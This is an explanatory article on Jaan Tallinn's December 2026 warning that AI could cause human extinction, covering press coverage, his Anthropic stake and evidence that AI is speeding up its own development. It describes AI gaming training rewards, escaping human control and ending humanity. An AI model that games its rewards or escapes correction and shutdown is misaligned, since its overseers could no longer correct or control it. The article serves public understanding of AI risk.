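# Jaan Tallinn's December 2026 warning that AI could cause human extinction within years

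## What Tallinn said and how it was reported

On 5 December 2026 the BBC published an interview in which Jaan Tallinn said he expected artificial intelligence (AI) to cause human extinction within a few years unless governments act to keep it under human control. Tallinn is an Estonian investor who co-founded Skype, the internet calling service, and was an early backer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Laura Kuenssberg conducted the interview, and her programme *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* broadcast it the next day. Tallinn asked for a temporary halt to training AI models, during which people could continue to use existing models.

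According to Jowhar's *Anthropic Investor Warns Human Extinction Could Happen Within Years* (2026), Kuenssberg pressed Tallinn on what lay ahead if nobody acted to stop AI from outgrowing human control. He answered, "If there isn't action, I'd expect human extinction in the next few years." Jowhar is a small Somali news site that seems to have worked from another outlet's report, but other reports support the quotation. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, quotes the words "extinction in the next few years" and writes that Tallinn "expects" it. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026), which draws on the Belgian news agency Belga, has "the extinction of humanity within a few years", probably the same sentence translated into another language and back into English.

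Taken apart, the warning contains five claims:

1. AI is speeding up its own development.
2. That development will outrun people's ability to control it.
3. If nobody acts, human extinction is to be expected "in the next few years".
4. No government has yet grasped this.
5. Developers should stop training models for now, while current models stay in use.

The reports quote Tallinn directly on some points and paraphrase him on others. The fullest quotation about AI speeding up its own development is in Webb's *Jaan Tallinn warns of extinction in the next few years* (2026), on the news site El-Balad.com. Tallinn describes systems "accelerating exponentially" because AI capabilities are "feeding back into creating more AI capabilities and faster", and concludes that "that process needs to stop". He conceded "increased awareness" among governments but thought they were "still like nowhere". The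 Trump administration had blocked a leading Anthropic model from going on general release, and he saw that as a step in the right direction. *Jaan Tallinn calls for AI training moratorium to prevent extinction* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman (not the British weekly), reports that the moratorium would let people take the next steps more carefully and with better information.

The claim that AI will escape human control has the least support in the record. It appears in Kuenssberg's question and in reporters' summaries, such as the one in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026), where Tallinn warns of a process that "could outpace human oversight". No outlet quotes Tallinn explaining why faster development would leave people unable to control AI, so the reported remarks don't establish how acceleration would lead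 to extinction.

### Training, self-improvement and control

Tallinn's request concerns training, the process by which a model acquires its abilities. The request matters most for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

Developers begin with a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network processes an enormous amount of text and at each point predicts the next word or fragment of a word. Software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers to make the right answer more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict what comes next. Researchers track progress with pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has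 not seen. The loss is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

In the later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, and an automatic test or a grader scores each attempt. Training then strengthens the tendencies that led to high scores. Dina describes RL as the stage that teaches skills such as coding, and cites Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, as saying that developers measure pretraining loss before RL starts, so the figure excludes the gains from RL. "Training" in Tallinn's request could mean either stage or both.

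The idea behind Tallinn's "feeding back" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI could kill us all* defines "self-improving" as an AI's ability to produce more capable versions of itself. The idea covers everything from engineers using AI to write code and run experiments, while people choose the goals and check the results, to AI development with no human involvement. How fast such a loop runs depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. If the rate of progress stays proportional to the capability already reached, capability grows exponentially, doubling in equal periods. If each advance makes the next one much harder, progress can become very slow. Tallinn said "exponentially" without naming the quantity that is growing, so the word is better read as "fast,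 and getting faster" than as a measured rate.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Training does not guarantee this, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well on a test, and the model can learn to do so in ways nobody wanted. Alignment is harder for superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence, because people may be unable to judge whether its work is good. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as writing in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

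Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. It differs from a failure of alignment, which people can repair as long as they can still switch the system off and retrain it, though the repair may be expensive. If they lose that ability, they can no longer change what the system is pursuing. Loss of control also differs from extinction, because people could lose the ability to direct AI systems and go on living.

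### "Could" and "expect"

The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, carried a very short item from the Turkish news agency Anadolu under a headline that AI "could" cause human extinction within years. The item correctly reports the request for a halt and mentions that existing models would stay in use, but it leaves out the sentence with "I'd expect". That omission makes the claim much weaker. "Could" fits a chance of one in a hundred as well as nine in ten, while someone who expects an event, in the ordinary sense of the word, thinks it more likely than not.

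Many other outlets made the same choice. Daily Baltic wrote in *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) that humanity "could face extinction". Kitson (2026), in *Skype co-founder agrees that unregulated AI could destroy humanity*, does not quote Tallinn directly. The Brussels Times opens with "could" and uses "expected" only several paragraphs later, so a reader who stops early sees only the weaker claim.

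Some people who work on AI do choose the weaker word "could". Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, said in September that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". Tallinn names the same period but, in the words Jowhar quotes, says he expects extinction if nobody acts.

A headline can also overstate the warning by dropping the "if". Tallinn made a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if a stated condition holds. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction has a 60% chance if governments do nothing, that governments have a 50% chance of acting, and that action removes the danger entirely. The overall chance of extinction is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Someone with those views would expect extinction if governments did nothing, but would still think survival more likely overall.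 Tallinn did not say how likely he thinks governments are to act, though "nowhere" sounds pessimistic.

The reports also differ on the condition. In Jowhar's quotation, Tallinn forecasts extinction if no action is taken. In Dina's paraphrase the condition is that AI is not kept under human control, and in Daily Baltic it is that AI slips beyond control. The last two versions forecast only what happens once control has failed. For the quoted forecast, Tallinn has to be right both that people will lose control without action and that losing control will lead to extinction. If extinction can come only by that route, the two probabilities multiply. Even at 70% each, the product is 49%, just short of "more likely than not". The quoted sentence is therefore a considerably bolder forecast than Dina's paraphrase, and it is the version to test because it is in Tallinn's own words.

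### Years, training and a reversed request

The News International's *Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity* (2026) changed the timing of the warning. In its subheading, Tallinn warns of extinction "in the next five years", while the quotation about governments further down keeps "the next few years". Five is a reasonable guess at what "few" means, but Tallinn did not set the December 2031 deadline it implies. The article also garbles the main forecast. Its sentence about the lack of action to stop AI from surpassing human control breaks off at "then he expected".

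Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *Anthropic yatırımcısı Tallinn, "yapay zeka kontrol altına alınmazsa insanlığın yok olacağı"*, made a worse error by reversing Tallinn's request. It gives his forecast correctly, including its condition, but says he stressed that the development of AI models should be sped up. This makes no sense alongside the warning in the same sentence about AI developing without human intervention, and it contradicts the agency's own English item in The Express Tribune. TRT Haber's *Anthropic yatırımcısı Tallinn*, also in Turkish, correctly reports a call to stop further training. The error is most likely a translation or editing mistake, perhaps a confusion with Tallinn's complaint that AI is accelerating.

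Smaller differences in wording affect what Tallinn seems to be asking for. Jowhar and Webb describe a moratorium on "further training" of AI models, while the Express Tribune and Kitson describe a halt to training new models. On its face, a moratorium on further training would also stop a company from improving an existing model with more reinforcement learning, which a halt to training new models might not do. None of the outlets puts either phrase in quotation marks, so these reports don't show which one Tallinn meant.

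The full title of Dina's article applies "that process needs to stop" to AI training. In Webb's longer quotation, "that process" refers to AI capabilities feeding back into making more AI. Tallinn does want training to stop, so the title does not misrepresent his position, but it conflates what he fears with the remedy he proposes. Someone could share his fear but prefer a narrower remedy, such as limiting the use of AI in AI research.

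Tallinn described the feedback as happening now. Daily Baltic instead wrote that models "could begin" improving themselves without human intervention, and The Brussels Times wrote that they "may become capable" of expanding their abilities independently. Tallinn may well believe both claims, but the evidence for them differs. Records of how AI companies work today can confirm that AI helps to build AI, while AI building AI without people remains a prediction.

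Several articles also report other news from that week alongside the interview. Jowhar, The Brussels Times and Kitson all mention the US National Security Agency's warning that AI could weaken encryption and its later statement that it saw no immediate and widespread threat. The News International and The New Statesman add AI-assisted cyberattacks on the British and Canadian governments and resignations from AI companies over safety. None of the outlets reports that Tallinn cited these events as evidence. The New Statesman article also includes first-person opinions, calling the warning "particularly unsettling" and the dismissal of such warnings as hype "a mistake".

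The articles all go back to one interview, so their number adds little confirmation. Daily Baltic, for example, took its account from the Estonian broadcaster ERR, which took it from the BBC. Where the versions conflict, direct quotations in English are the most reliable, followed by paraphrases and then headlines.

### What Tallinn left open

In the remarks the press reported, Tallinn did not describe how AI would cause extinction. He named no weapon, disease, or failure of food or power supplies, and he did not explain why an AI system beyond human control would kill everyone rather than ignore or rule them. A television interview leaves little room for such detail, but anyone who wants to test the forecast has to look for the mechanism elsewhere, including in Tallinn's other statements.

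He gave no probability either, and "expect" could mean anything from 51% to near certainty. Others had been more exact that autumn. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". These figures are not directly comparable with Tallinn's forecast, because only his is conditional on nobody acting. But that condition would have to raise the probability a lot to explain the gap between "10%" and "I'd expect".

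Tallinn also gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to check even in principle. It would fail only if governments took no action and humanity still existed after "a few years", and he did not say how long that period is or what would count as action. He welcomed the American government's decision to stop the release of an Anthropic model but still placed governments "nowhere", so by "action" he must mean much more than blocking a single release. The moratorium is the only measure on that scale that the reports attribute to him.

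## How much weight the speaker adds

Tallinn gave the BBC his conclusion without his reasoning, so viewers had to decide how far to trust him. The answer depends partly on what he knows about AI and partly on what he stands to gain or lose if people believe him. His record also matters, because someone who has held a view for many years, while his own fortunes changed, is less likely to have adopted it for convenience.

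### What Tallinn knows

Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia, studied physics and ran a computer games company. He then helped build Kazaa, a program that let people copy music and films directly from one another's computers. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz says Kazaa accounted for half of all internet traffic at its peak. Skype used similar technology for calls, and eBay bought the company in 2005 for $2.5 billion.

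Skype also gave Tallinn first-hand experience of exponential growth. In April 2026 he told Manifold, a podcast by the physicist Stephen Hsu, that within days of the launch he had plotted Skype's growth on a logarithmic scale to see how many months it could continue before Skype ran out of people on the planet. That experience is useful for someone who warns that AI is speeding up its own development, though it also illustrates that exponential growth stops when something runs out.

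While still at Skype, in 2007 or 2008, Tallinn came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. According to Semafor's 2023 article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, the two men talked for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. Tallinn looked for flaws in the argument and found none. He began presenting it to people who would take it more seriously coming from a founder of Skype. This led him to co-found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge with the philosopher Hugh Price, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, with the physicist Max Tegmark and others.

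Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, instead traces Tallinn's concern to his investment in the London AI company DeepMind. That is probably wrong, since DeepMind was founded in 2010, a year after the airport meeting. The order matters because it shows that Tallinn was persuaded by reasoning anyone could read, before he had seen the inside of an AI company.

Tallinn did have access to AI companies. He was an early investor in DeepMind, sat on its board until Google bought it in 2014, and led Anthropic's first funding round. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he joked that he invested in AI companies to hang around in their kitchens and talk about the dangers. His access also gave him useful information. In the same interview, he reported that people training large models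 were not yet seeing diminishing returns from more computing power, more than a year before ChatGPT made this widely apparent.

Tallinn has been open about the limits of his knowledge. He does not train models himself, and in a 2024 appearance on Manifold he said he was no expert on how far training would scale. By April 2026 he was also at some distance from Anthropic, the company named in the headlines. He told Manifold that as Anthropic's board had grown, each stakeholder had "less and less voice", and that events there moved too fast for someone who lived elsewhere to follow. He had played no direct part in Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, its most capable model at the time. He had also turned down a seat on its board, which he saw as a conflict of interest that would hinder his work with the Future of Life Institute. "Anthropic investor" is therefore accurate but may lead readers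 to imagine someone with inside knowledge of the latest models, when he is better described as a technically literate observer with excellent contacts.

### The Anthropic stake

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, 16 days before the BBC published the interview. *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic's IPO?* (Varghese) puts the amount raised at $81.3 billion, and *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) puts the company's valuation at roughly $1.5 trillion.

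Forbes estimated that month that Tallinn had invested about $60 million in Anthropic and that his stake was worth $18.3 billion at the close of the first day's trading. By those figures, his stake was worth roughly 300 times what he had invested. The investors in Faisal's article, who bought in when the company was worth tens of billions, made about 15 times their money.

The stake comes to a little over 1% of the company. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Creates $166 Billion Fortune For Seven Co-Founders* values each founder's holding at about $24 billion, so Tallinn's is worth roughly three-quarters as much. His stake is also worth about twenty times his entire fortune in 2019, which one business publication, cited by Kahn, estimated at $900 million. Much of his wealth now probably depends on the share price of a company whose main work he wants governments to suspend.

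A stake in Anthropic as large as Tallinn's would normally push a person to play down the danger. He made a similar point in April about people who dismiss the risk, borrowing Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to explain something to a man whose job depends on not understanding it. The remark applies to shareholders too. His stake is therefore a better reason to discount his praise of Anthropic than to discount his warning. He told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and in 2026 he praised its "self-restraint" over Mythos. Both judgements may be right, but he gains if customers and regulators agree with them.

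### Does talk of extinction sell AI?

Critics of the AI industry often suspect that extinction warnings are a kind of advertising. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying the product is extraordinarily powerful, which could attract customers, investors and politicians' attention.

Tallinn accepts part of this. On Manifold he said the head of an AI company might talk about extinction out of sincere belief, or because many talented AI researchers take the risk seriously and would rather work for a leader who does too. As evidence he pointed to Mark Zuckerberg, whom he considers dismissive of the danger and who ended up paying billions to attract researchers. Tallinn concluded that people should be somewhat unsure why company leaders raise the subject, though he was "pretty sure" that many of them mean it.

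The suspicion that the warning is advertising fits Tallinn less well than it fits a chief executive. He was giving this warning long before Anthropic existed. *Skype and Kazza Founder Jaan Tallinn in Australia*, an early article by Moses in the Sydney Morning Herald, reports him saying that intelligent machines could threaten human existence and that gorillas show how badly things go for the second most intelligent species. The timing was also odd for an advertisement, since excitement about Anthropic's power would have been most valuable before the company sold its shares. And he was asking governments to stop the company from making its next product. In 2023 he had already told Semafor of Anthropic that "they're dealing with dangerous stuff and I'm not sure if they should be."

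A sceptic can fairly reply that calling for a halt costs Tallinn nothing if nobody expects one. If a halt would halve Anthropic's share price, and the interview made a halt more likely by one chance in a thousand, his expected loss would be 0.001 × $9.15 billion, or about $9 million. That is a twentieth of one per cent of his stake. Speaking against his financial interest on television is evidence of his sincerity, but the expected loss is too small to prove it.

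The warning could also help sell AI, whatever Tallinn intended. Someone who reads that an Anthropic investor fears extinction may well conclude that Anthropic's models are very good. But this doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

### Would a halt protect the leaders?

The remedy also invites suspicion because Tallinn could profit from it. He owns more than 1% of a leading AI developer. Companies that are behind catch up by training new models, so if everyone had to stop training on the same day while existing models stayed on sale, whichever company was ahead would stay ahead and would no longer have to pay for the next round of training.

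Anthropic's valuation is a problem for this theory. Investors who value a company at $1.5 trillion are paying mostly for products it hasn't made yet. If they expected the shares to settle at 25 times annual profit, for instance, Anthropic would have to earn $60 billion a year. During a halt, it would have to earn that from its existing models while competitors sold theirs and probably cut their prices. Even if a halt made Anthropic's lead permanent, the company might be worth less than if it kept competing in a growing market with no assured lead.

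Whether a halt would protect the leading companies also depends on its design. A ban on all new training would keep the other companies behind, while a ban only above some level of capability or computing power would stop the leaders and let the others catch up. The pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 had a threshold of this kind, and so did the cap on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) that Tallinn favoured that year. Those proposals would have hurt Anthropic more than its smaller rivals. In December, however, The Express Tribune reported a request to halt the training of new models without mentioning a threshold, and a halt without one could protect incumbents. The terms of any halt therefore deserve scrutiny, even if everyone who asks for one is sincere.

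The Brussels Times reports that Tallinn welcomed the Trump administration's block on an Anthropic model. It is also hard to see why he would do this if he were trying to raise the value of his shares, since the block affected Anthropic directly and gave it no obvious protection from competitors.

### Gifts, and a reason for investing

Tallinn has funded research on AI risk since shortly after he met Yudkowsky. Kahn lists MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford among the recipients, along with a less typical gift to Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. Tallinn gave Faculty 350 units of the cryptocurrency Ether in 2018 and 50 Bitcoins in 2020, together worth about $750,000 at the time, for work on making AI systems fair and easier to understand. He argued that the same techniques might make it safer to deploy something smarter than people.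 SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a short biography, also lists him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

The gifts are good evidence that he means what he says, because he started making them long before he had Anthropic shares to defend. But the listing means he could now give much more. In April he estimated that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety. At the first-day closing price, his stake would pay for more than 18 years of that spending. What he does with the shares will be better evidence of his motives than another interview.

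Tallinn put money into AI companies despite these fears, and he has given much the same reason since at least 2021. He told the Future of Life Institute that the companies would get funding anyway, so by investing he could replace "profit maximizing money" and gain a voice. In 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he invested in the companies doing fundamental AI research for influence and "not to make money". He was investing his own fortune, so he could forgo profits in a way that venture capitalists, who answer to their backers, could not.

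Tallinn's hope of having a say in the companies he funded has largely failed, by his own account. In 2023, after Anthropic and other companies he had funded declined to sign the call for a pause, he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". A year later he said on Manifold that he did not tell Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to stop, because it wouldn't work. By April 2026 he doubted that he could make any company do something it did not want to do. Anthropic's listing has not improved his position, since the founders keep majority voting control, according to the Free Press Journal. Tallinn had also declined a board seat, the strongest formal voice on offer, though he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted, to join the board instead. He declined because of a conflict of interest, which is a respectable reason, but owning $18.3 billion of the company's shares creates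 much the same conflict without giving him a director's vote.

The argument about displacing other investors has held up a little better, though it was always incomplete. An investor whom Tallinn crowded out of Anthropic could have invested in a competitor instead. Tallinn also did more than take another investor's place, because he led the $124 million first round, and a lead investor usually negotiates the terms and reassures the others. That role is hard to reconcile with his 2024 statement on Manifold that he was "always like a small investor" who tried not to speed companies up. He had seen the problem when he invested. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety but that "this is proliferation", because one more competitor could speed up the race. Whatever his early money displaced, it soon became a tiny share of Anthropic's funding. His $60 million is less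 than a thousandth of what the company raised from its listing alone.

His explanation is a believable account of his motives, but it is a weak defence of the results. If his forecast is right, he helped to start one of the companies bringing the danger closer. That counts against his judgement about which remedies will work, but it doesn't make the forecast less likely to be true.

### What changed between 2009 and 2026

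| When | What he said about the danger | What he wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | Intelligent machines could threaten human existence | More care | Moses |
| April 2021 | AI is the greatest extinction risk "in the next 10 or 50 years" | Safety research and better coordination | Future of Life Institute |
| Spring 2023 | These may be the last years in which humans are in charge | A six-month pause, then a cap on training compute | The Cognitive Revolution and Semafor |
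| Spring 2024 | Experiments with frontier models are "completely reckless" | Certified data centres, liability laws and global off switches | Manifold |
| April 2026 | AI that no longer needs humans is probably years away, not decades | A much slower pace and public pressure for rules | Manifold |
| December 2026 | Extinction is to be expected within a few years if nobody acts | A halt to training new models | The Express Tribune |

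Tallinn's core argument has hardly changed. He has always held that humans run the planet because they are the most capable species on it, and that they will lose that position if they build something more capable. The near end of his 2021 range was 2031, and "a few years" from December 2026 points to about the same time, but he no longer allows for a wait until the 2070s. These interviews don't show him replacing one missed date with another, as people who predict the end of the world often do.

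Tallinn has turned to more drastic remedies as earlier ones disappointed him. He first paid for research, then tried to influence companies from within, and then lobbied governments. In April he said that lobbying had made little progress with the Trump administration and that he was turning to building popular demand for rules. The BBC interview fits that plan. He was speaking as a campaigner, and campaigners have a reason to choose the strongest wording they can defend.

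Tallinn's largest change in 2026 is in how sure he sounds. In April he said that nobody knows how the future will unfold, and he was reluctant to give odds because he feared a self-fulfilling prophecy. Seven months later he said that he would expect extinction if nobody acted. The rapid progress of AI in between could account for the difference, as could the condition that nobody acts. In April he had also argued that campaigners should say what they are really worried about, even when a milder concern such as job losses would win people over more easily. He probably believes the December sentence, though he might put it less starkly in a longer conversation.

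### What his word can settle

Tallinn's history shows that he understands the technology well enough to give an informed warning, and that he did not invent the danger to sell shares in Anthropic.

The fact that Tallinn gave this warning is only weak evidence that he is right. A warning is strong evidence only if the speaker would probably have kept quiet had there been no danger, and Tallinn was warning about AI long before there were systems like today's. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 95% chance he would give this warning if the danger were real and an 85% chance if it were not. Someone who began with a 10% belief in the danger should then move to about 11%. The shift in his time frame is more informative, because he seems to have made it in response to events. In 2021 he said that diminishing returns from computing power would reassure him, because they would suggest that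 something fundamental was missing and that there was still time. But the events he is responding to are mostly public, so anyone who counts both the events and his reaction to them is counting the same evidence twice.

Tallinn's agreement with other prominent voices also adds less than it might seem to. Yudkowsky persuaded him in the first place, and he told Manifold that he mostly defers to other forecasters on when the danger will arrive. He claimed no secret knowledge there either, and said the case rested on "reasonable arguments" that AI progress was making stronger. Readers can check those arguments without taking his word for anything.

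## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Good evidence now supports Tallinn's first claim, that AI is speeding up its own development. This is the easiest of his five claims to check, because AI companies keep records of how they build their models. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that help from AI probably explains most of the difference.

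Tallinn's phrase "accelerating exponentially" also suggests that the feedback will keep progress speeding up. Whether it will depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find, which nobody has measured well.

### Which parts of the work AI does

To improve a frontier model, researchers think of a change, write code for it, test it on a small model and interpret the result. Successful changes go into a full-size training run, which uses chips that also have to be designed and manufactured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives figures for several of these steps.

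By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% that month, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. That success rate needs some caution because Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded.

Claude is also good at running experiments once somebody has set the goal. Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its next frontier model 52 times faster, because engineers have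 presumably already removed most of the waste from its real training code, while the test starts from code with plenty left to remove.

In another experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not fully carry over to full-size models.

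Anthropic still saw a large gap between Claude and its researchers in choosing what to work on. To track that gap, it found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The rise is more informative, though with only 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

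The rest of the loop depends on physical things. AI can help engineers design a chip, but a factory still has to make it, and a new design usually takes years to reach data centres in large numbers. Anthropic says that chip fabrication and the electricity grid, among other things, could set the pace instead of intelligence. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the biggest training runs take three or four months. People could also become a bottleneck. If Claude writes code faster than they can review it, they must either slow it down or leave some of its code unread.

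### When feedback leads to acceleration

Economists have a standard equation for research that improves its own tools. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · A^λ

Here A is the level of AI software and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. The term A^λ represents research effort. Effort grows with A because better AI can do more research, and λ measures how much progress the extra effort produces. The term A^(1−β) represents the effect of past discoveries, and a large β means each discovery makes the next one much harder to find. The constant θ sets the overall speed.

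Setting β to 1 only chooses a scale for A, and it leaves a single number, λ, to describe the feedback. Call it the return, r. The equation becomes dA/dt = θ · A^r, and each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four go like this:

| Return r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 9.7 months | 5.2 months | 41 months |
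| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 27.6 months | 95 months |
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 months | 192 months | 372 months |

The bottom row describes a fixed number of researchers working without help from AI. Researchers at r = 0.7 finish the five doublings 23 years sooner than this group, but each doubling still takes them longer than the last. So AI can speed up AI research a great deal without making progress accelerate.

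Growth is exponential at r = 1 and faster than exponential above that. At r = 1.3, the equation gives an infinite number of doublings in 64 months. That can't happen, so some limit that the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would have to slow growth before then.

Published estimates of r are very uncertain. In a 2025 analysis for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Five doublings would take about 14 months at the top of that range and more than 13 years at the bottom. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated returns from the history of several kinds of software, including a chess program, and got figures both above and below 1. These estimates all rest largely on what human programmers achieved, often on software much simpler than a frontier model.

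Doing better is hard because researchers need to know how the cost of progress changes as the easy gains run out. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and found that each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Researchers can't calculate r from that single figure. They would need the cost at many stages of the contest, and some reason to think that frontier models behave the same way.

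Estimates of software progress may also include gains that come from having more chips. Some methods barely help a small model but help a large one a lot, so part of the apparent improvement in software occurs only because companies train on more chips each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, that part would disappear. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the case for runaway progress through software alone, but he thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and the number of chips changes little in that time. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

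Chips also matter more directly, because researchers need them to run experiments. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research equals researcher output raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power raised to the power 0.45. Suppose r is 1.3 when AI labour and computing power grow together. If computing power stayed fixed, r would fall to 1.3 × 0.55, or about 0.7, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Better software would make this fall smaller, because experiments would need less computing power.

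Kwa estimates that computing power is in practice tripling every year, which by the same formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year even if AI gives no help. This makes feedback hard to detect in a trend line. For example, Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. An r above 1 would shorten the doubling time, but faster growth in spending could too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

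### More code, but how much more research?

The best-known figure in Anthropic's June report is that the company's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Kwa used the figure to estimate the effect on research. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and that research output is the square root of the product of code and other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. Under these assumptions, 8 times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person. The estimate barely changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for the other work. Kwa also ruled out the possibility that code is useless without a matching amount of other work, because researchers would then have had no reason to write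 more than about twice as much code.

The quality of the code makes more difference. METR ran a trial in early 2025 that let programmers use AI on some tasks and not on others. The ten who completed both kinds of task wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when AI was allowed, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, Kwa's figure drops to around 2. People also write code they would not have bothered with before, because it now takes so little effort. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and says others at METR disagree.

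Under Greenblatt's formula, if researchers worked 2.8 times faster, research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times faster, because they would still have to wait for their experiments to run. That fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress.

Researchers' own impressions are a poor check on these calculations. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. That result is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's staff work today, because AI tools are far better now and the staff have much more practice with them, but it is a good reason not to rely on polls.

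Outside AI companies, a lot of extra code has led to little extra software. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build and check that the code is good enough, and AI's code often isn't. According to a March 2026 finding in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

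The study by Demirer and colleagues is a strong reason not to treat lines of code as progress. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, where code can be valuable even if nobody ever releases it. For example, a script that runs once can show that an idea doesn't work. The important measure at Anthropic is how fast the models improve.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR tried to measure whether AI was speeding up its own development at Anthropic. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, examined Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a single capability score. Anthropic calculates it from many tests, much as the research group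 Epoch AI does for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

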